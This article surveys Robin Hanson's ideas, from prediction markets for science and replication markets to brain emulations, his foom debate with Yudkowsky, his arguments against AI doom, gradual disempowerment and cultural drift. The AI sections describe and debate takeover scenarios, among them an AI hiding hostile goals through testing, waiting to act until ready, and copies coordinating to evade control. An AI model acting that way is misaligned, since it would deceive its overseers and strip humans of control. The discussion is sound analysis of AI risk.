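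The delay would help pay for the judging. One dollar grows to a million in 204 years at 7 per cent a year after inflation, the average return on American shares from 1871 to 2021. Historians might assess a random 1 per cent of scholars, and only bets on those scholars would count. Hanson would ask the historians how influential each scholar *should* have been if others had chosen more fairly whom to listen to, so that skill at office politics earns no credit.

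This is also his answer to the difficulty that reform needs support from the people who benefit from the present system. Academics justify their rankings as the best available guide to intellectual progress. If a public price conflicted with those rankings, Hanson could ask why they weren't trading on their superior knowledge. But they could reply that they don't trust historians two centuries from now, and funders who want prestige now may not care what the price is.

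Future historians may also repeat today's judgments of scholars, since famous scholars leave fuller records. Hanson suggests first having separate teams of historians rank thinkers from several centuries ago and compare their results. Agreement would show that the method is consistent, though the teams could share a bias from using the same archives.

A reader of Overcoming Bias thought scientists would copy whatever features raised a study's price, manipulating their data if necessary. The reader thought prices for such work could stay high for years, and pointed to a gene variant that more than 1,400 studies had linked to depression and other disorders before a large study found it useless. Hanson answered that this problem already exists, so his plan could still be an improvement if it didn't make the problem worse.

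### Paying investors for speed

The episode's show notes link to an article by Daniel Van Zant, who shares Hanson's view that academic funding rewards prestige and protects established ideas. In *Breakthrough Incentive Markets*, he proposes that the public and foundations pay into a pool that investors receive once someone solves a stated problem. Each investor's stake and eventual payout are fixed, so only an earlier solution can raise the yearly return. An investment that doubles, for example, earns about 19 per cent a year if the solution takes four years and about 7 per cent if it takes ten. Investors therefore have a reason to find and fund research that would speed up the solution.

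Van Zant illustrates this with an invented story about antibiotic resistance. A pool starts at $115 million, investors give $3.7 million to a researcher whose grant application had failed, and a treatment wins approval in 2033. Early investors earn about 24 per cent a year.

Hanson's markets reward people for knowing the answer before others do, while this one is more like a prize with outside investors. Van Zant points out that investors gain whichever team succeeds, so they have reason to share information. But they also have reason to let someone else pay, because an investor who holds 5 per cent of the claims and funds a project alone bears the whole cost and gets only 5 per cent of the benefit.

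### What replication markets have found

Researchers have tested Hanson's idea most thoroughly on replication. The journalist Ed Yong, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), says this began when the economist Anna Dreber was doubting a "cute" psychology study over drinks and Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper. After a laboratory test, economists opened a market on psychology studies that other teams were repeating. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes two more early trials, one on 18 economics experiments and one on 21 social science studies from Nature and Science.

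Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects in *Predicting replicability*. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* gives the hit rates, counting a price above 0.50 as a forecast of success. There are two newer comparisons. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied classic findings in social psychology and decision making, and *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared markets with a simple statistical predictor.

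| Test | Studies | Markets | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four early projects | About 104 | 73% correct (76 of 104) | Surveys: 66% correct (68 of 103) |
| Classic findings | 28 | Correlation with results: 0.43 | Surveys: 0.26 |
| Markets against statistics | 70 | Brier score: 0.220 | Statistical predictor: 0.216 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, and neither method in the last row did much better than that. The comparison also reuses market forecasts from Gordon and colleagues, so it isn't a new trial.

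Markets have also been too optimistic. For the 28 classic findings, prices implied that 70 per cent would replicate and the survey implied 65 per cent, but only 16 (57 per cent) did. A much larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found a similar rate, with 151 of 274 claims replicating.

Experts evidently have some idea which findings will hold up, but having them bet reveals only a little more than asking them. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, market prices for 41 experiments correlated at 0.90 with average survey answers. This counts against Hanson's claim that academics need a financial stake to give honest estimates. But the survey answers had no effect on anyone's career, so they can't show how honest people would be if jobs and grants depended on what they said.

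### Slow questions and the uses of peer review

Replication is also an easy case for a market, because a new experiment settles the bet by a rule fixed in advance. Many important questions take decades to settle. Hanson replies that people buy forty-year bonds without expecting to hold them to the end, and traders could likewise sell their bets as opinion shifts. He concedes that very long bets give weaker incentives, because little new information arrives each year and a well-informed trader may wait decades for others to agree.

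Other questions may never get a clear answer. Hanson would let judges declare a question too vague, and would have traders bet on the answer only if it could be settled. To pay for careful judging, he suggests a lottery. Suppose a market holds $10, judges may take at most a tenth of it, and they charge $5. The $10 goes into a lottery with a one in five chance of paying $50. If it wins, a tenth of the money covers the judges' fee. If it loses, all the bets become worthless and nobody needs a verdict. This keeps costs down, but it adds a lot of luck for anyone who bet because they knew the answer.

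Peer reviewers can also find a mistake in a paper and tell the author how to fix it, which a price can't do. Hanson's plan would still allow this, since journals would keep publishing and laboratories could use peer review internally if it helped them win bets. He objects to letting reviewers' approval decide who gets money and jobs. He argues that if experts judge finished work more reliably than proposals, a funder who pays for results can supervise both judges and researchers less closely. Ordinary prizes have the same advantage and don't require betting.

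## Brain emulations and Hanson's case against AI doom

This section draws on Hanson's writing and on interviews other than the Theories of Everything episode for his views on brain emulations (ems) and AI doom. AI doom is the prediction that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. On both topics, he starts from economics and history and asks what would change once machines could do human work.

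### An economy of copied workers

*The Age of Em* predicts that brain emulations will start a new economic era within about a century. According to *Reason*, the scenario needs three technologies: fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and detailed models of brain cells. The scan would record how the cells of one person's brain connect, and the models would describe how each cell responds to signals, so engineers could run the mind on a computer without understanding how it thinks.

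Ems' wages would stay low because ems are cheap to copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that an em costs $2 an hour in hardware and energy and employers pay $10 an hour for its work. Whoever makes another copy gains $8 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $2. Human wages can stay well above subsistence for generations because a new worker takes some twenty years to raise, whereas a new em starts work at once with all the original's training.

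In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and most would last only a few hours before ending or retiring. All humans would have to retire too, though he expects them to be rich as a group. They would live on their investments, so people who owned nothing would need some other support.

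Hanson reassures readers that almost all animals and most humans in history have lived near subsistence. Bryan Caplan, the economist who took Hanson's UFO bet, replied on Econlib in 2016 that hearing this about their own child would not make any parent feel better.

The growth forecast is even more extreme. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives the baseline as an economy that at least doubles every month. The book's website, quoted in *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, says it may double "every few weeks". Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal:

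| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Over 160,000 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |
| 15 years (roughly today's rate) | About 5 per cent |

Hanson extrapolates such figures from history. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 to 20 years under industry. The doubling time fell 250-fold, then 50- to 67-fold. A similar drop from 15 years would give a doubling time of about three weeks to four months. Two earlier drops are weak evidence for a forecast, but Hanson adds that a fully automated factory could already double its own capacity in a few months. For the whole economy to double that quickly, mines, power stations and construction would have to grow as fast. Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim".

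The book also assumes that ems will arrive before any other cheap human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. Language models, which need no brain scan, already make some programmers far more productive. Hanson told Geoff Nielsen in a 2026 interview, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that he now expects ems to take longer than he had hoped, but he still sees a "substantial chance" that they will come first. He also thinks that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with at least a 1 per cent chance deserves one of them.

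The wage argument assumes only that copying is cheap, so it doesn't depend on this bet. Any AI system that could do a person's whole job would push wages towards the cost of running the system. Much of the book's other detail would not carry over to other kinds of AI, because Hanson derived it from what we know about people.

### The foom debate

In 2008 Hanson debated foom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him at the time. Foom is a sudden jump in which one AI system improves itself far past all rivals. Both men expected AI to dominate the world eventually, but Yudkowsky thought one machine might do it so quickly that nobody could correct a mistake in its goals.

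Yudkowsky's argument rests on feedback. A company that buys better tools still relies on the same human brains to think of the next improvement, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system that thinks of the next improvement. He expected such a process either to fade out or to explode. For example, if each round of improvement yields 90% as much as the last, the total never exceeds ten times the first gain. If each round yields 10% more than the last, the fiftieth gain is over 100 times as large as the first.

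Hanson compared this to UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another so well that it plans to keep them secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

He set out the assumptions behind the doom story in *AI Risk, Again* (2023):

- One small AI project finds an innovation that makes it more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and keeps rivals from using it.
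- Its owners don't notice the danger in time.
- The system is an agent with its own plans, and not merely a tool.
- Its goals, which had seemed to match its owners', become radically different.
- It uses its power to destroy us.

### Pulling ahead

Hanson's main objection is that innovations have always been small compared with the world economy. The largest were those behind the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each lifted much of the existing world along with it. Records of locomotive speed show the more usual pattern of many small gains and a few larger ones.

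In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), an interview published by the political writer Richard Hanania, Hanson said that any ordinary company is already a superintelligence of sorts, since it can do far more than one person and can improve itself. Yet a company with 100,000 employees doesn't grow 100,000 times faster. He also argued that doubling the number of researchers wouldn't double economic growth, so doubling their speed wouldn't either. Most useful knowledge is also specific. Running a coal plant requires knowing where the pipes are as well as understanding thermodynamics, and an AI would have to learn such details from the world, no faster than the world allows.

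*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that past trends can't rule out a new mechanism. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would end humanity, we would study the physics of the explosion, and the fact that earlier economic changes took decades would be irrelevant. This is a fair criticism of relying on trends alone, but Hanson also offers a mechanism, the slow accumulation of specific knowledge.

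Yudkowsky has since argued that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having better algorithms, because evolution could have enlarged the brain quickly if size had been enough. That would be an example of one discovery having enormous effects. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied by citing Joseph Henrich's evidence that humans owe their success mostly to passing on knowledge, and Suzana Herculano-Houzel's evidence that large primates struggle to find enough food for a bigger brain. Hanson takes a similar view but has said that evidence of important differences in brain architecture between humans and other primates would influence him.

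Competition between AI companies partly supports Hanson's case. In the Nielsen interview, he pointed to a group of especially good, openly released Chinese models that people thought might undercut the leading American companies. This suggests that developers can't keep their innovations from rivals for long. But even a short lag matters when progress is fast. If two economies doubled every month, one that was three months behind would be an eighth the size of the other.

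A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* expected a more concentrated market, because a few products dominate operating systems, browsers and search. But even a company with most of the market would be far from the lead over the whole world that foom requires.

### Going unnoticed and going wrong

Hanson expects owners to notice trouble because organizations monitor and test their software. He finds it hard to imagine a taxi-scheduling program secretly planning to take over the world without any of its programmers seeing the code for the plan. He also expects any transition to last about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems.

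Commenters on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* thought Hanson overrated testing. The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed in a widely used encryption library for about two years, and the Log4Shell flaw went unnoticed for about seven. One commenter defended Hanson, noting that companies investigate when customers leave. Another replied that a hostile AI would have no reason to lower revenue by behaving badly before it was ready to act.

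Hanson told Hanania that nearly all useful computer systems were specialized tools, and that people who feared AI with goals could use AI that had none. This argument has weakened since 2023. Hanson now thinks the best software engineers may each manage many AIs. An AI given a project has to plan and act over many steps, though it may still have no lasting aims of its own.

Hanson also thinks a system that grew enormously would struggle to coordinate its own parts. The LessWrong reply *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* interprets this to mean that a superintelligence would have the same internal problems as a large firm. The comparison is uncertain because a firm's employees have separate careers and interests, while copies of one program might not.

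Hanson finds the change of goals especially strange, because the system would behave well in every test and then pursue goals almost unrelated to its owners' wishes. One reader of his essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) thought GPT-4 was plainly aligned compared with the raw model behind it. Others replied that an AI might have the wrong goals from the start, in which case its goals would not need to change.

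That reply weakens Hanson's objection, because good behaviour in tests might mean only that the tests missed the problem. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* thought researchers couldn't tell what was happening inside the leading models, which would leave them little to judge by except the models' output. But neither point shows that a model would be hostile in situations nobody has tested.

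A hostile AI would still need the means to win, and Hanson argues that a million comparable AIs would keep any one of them in check. He thinks people who fear a takeover within weeks invoke nanotechnology (machines that place individual atoms) because building tanks or missile factories would take too long. He doubts that an AI could develop such machines by calculation alone, without years of experiments. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that a superintelligence could build its own productive economy from scratch. This dispute, too, is about how much a mind can work out with little data.

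Hanania reports that Hanson puts the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1 per cent. Five independent steps with a 40 per cent chance each would give about that figure, but these steps aren't independent. If one system did overtake the world in a week, its owners would be much more likely to miss the danger, so anyone who takes the first step seriously should put the overall chance higher.

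### The argument for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued in 2019 that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more and have more resources later. He compared AI safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He also feared that years of early warnings would teach the public to ignore a real one.

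The argument depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in big jumps. If human-level AI were two centuries away on average but could arrive in a single leap, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year. Hanson agreed that this would justify preparing immediately. If progress comes in many small steps, the date is easier to predict and there is time to react.

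Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and said he would be very surprised to find a broadly experienced researcher who thought it was close. AI's progress since then makes that timeline look much too long. It also changes what his advice to wait for concrete systems implies, since there are now many to study.

Hanson disagrees that the time has come. In the Nielsen interview he says AI is "doing fine", and that regulators do best when they respond to specific harms that keep happening. He bets that the current boom won't be the last. He predicts that the software industry will triple in size and that AI will affect the economy about as much as the internet has, or a little more. He also fears that regulation could stop AI altogether, as he thinks it did with most of nuclear power's potential, and that slowing AI worldwide would require dangerous central control. His biggest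 worry about humanity's future in space is a world government strong enough to forbid growth.

### Descendants and the loss of control

Hanson's estimate of under 1 per cent covers only a sudden catastrophe. He accepts that AI will eventually run the world and leave everyone else at its mercy, much as farmers displaced foragers and industry displaced farmers. Permanent disempowerment also counts as AI doom, and he thinks something close to it is likely in the long run. Unlike most people who fear that outcome, he finds it acceptable.

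He argues that AIs will be our descendants, and told Nielsen that he means this literally. In Darwinian terms, a descendant is something in the future that shares features with you because you passed them on. Humans have long passed on features by copying each other's behaviour as well as through genes. Hanson thinks evolution made us wary of rivals who live alongside us and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. In his view, people who picture AI as an invading alien fleet are applying the wrong instinct. He adds that our own ancestors might disown us for abandoning their gods and traditions, though we readily claim them as our ancestors.

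Nielsen objected that making something differs from having a child. Another problem is that the definition covers any AI that people build and that shares features with them, including one that kills its makers. It also doesn't explain why people alive now should be content, since they might have to live alongside these AIs as their rivals as well as their ancestors.

Hanson relies on shared institutions to keep humans safe. Workers could kill retired people and take their property, but they don't, partly because everyone would wonder who was next. If AIs use the same laws and markets as humans, he expects them to leave human property alone for the same reason. Imperfect control would still cost something, as it does when managers enrich themselves at owners' expense. Hanson thinks humans could afford two to four times the present cost. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he adds that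 research on such problems has not found that smarter agents are harder to control. But it does find that agents are harder to control when they can hide information or coordinate easily, and copies of one AI model might do both.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) challenges Hanson's reliance on institutions with a scenario that requires no foom, secret plan or change of goals. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and people have less power to correct them. This can happen even if each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it.

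This is a stronger challenge to Hanson than foom, because it begins with the gradual, competitive change he expects. Retired people can vote and have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire themselves. AIs would have no such reasons to protect humans. Fear of setting a precedent might still deter AIs from attacking human property, but only while such an attack would seem to threaten their own property too.

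### Cultural drift and falling fertility

Hanson now thinks the larger threat to civilization is cultural drift, his term for a culture's norms changing in harmful directions because selection among cultures has become weak. He distinguishes evolution within a culture, which improves things like technology and business methods, from evolution of whole cultures, which shapes shared norms and requires many cultures to select from. As an analogy, he says that rivers, rainforests and coral reefs, which divide life into many small species, produced more of today's life than the open ocean did.

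In his account, four conditions determine whether cultures stay suited to their surroundings, and all four have worsened.

| Condition | Three centuries ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, with about a thousand people each | A few large ones, with elites sharing a global culture |
| Selection | Famine, disease and war removed failing cultures | Wealth, peace and health let them survive |
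| Pace of outside change | The economy doubled about every 1,000 years | It doubles about every 20 years |
| Change from inside | Strong attachment to tradition | Admiration for people who change the culture |

Falling fertility is his clearest example, since a species would not normally shrink in a time of peace and plenty. He expects population to peak, innovation to slow, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to replace the present culture within a few centuries. He says both groups have doubled every 20 years for a century. At that rate, a group of half a million would reach eight billion in 280 years. The forecast holds only if such groups keep their birth rates and their members as they grow. Hanson thinks they might also start to drift once they became large and rich.

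AI could end the labour shortage by multiplying, but Hanson doesn't think that would fix its cause, because AIs that inherited a single world culture could drift in the same way. He suggests letting competition for profit shape every part of their lives, including how they reproduce and govern themselves. This conflicts with his hope that AIs and humans will share institutions, because he thinks people have kept those parts of their own lives out of the market.

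Critics can accept all of this and still deny that drift is harmful. Selection favours whatever helps a culture spread, which may not make anyone's life better. If people have fewer children because they can choose how many to have, a lower birth rate may show that they are living as they wish. Hanson answers that people who value democracy, gender equality and open inquiry should want a culture with those values to survive, and the groups he expects to replace it might reject all three. But the selection whose loss he regrets worked through famine, conquest and war. He says that fierce competition between nations would have been a "healthy process of evolution", despite the destruction. Such a remedy could make people lose the values he wants them to protect.
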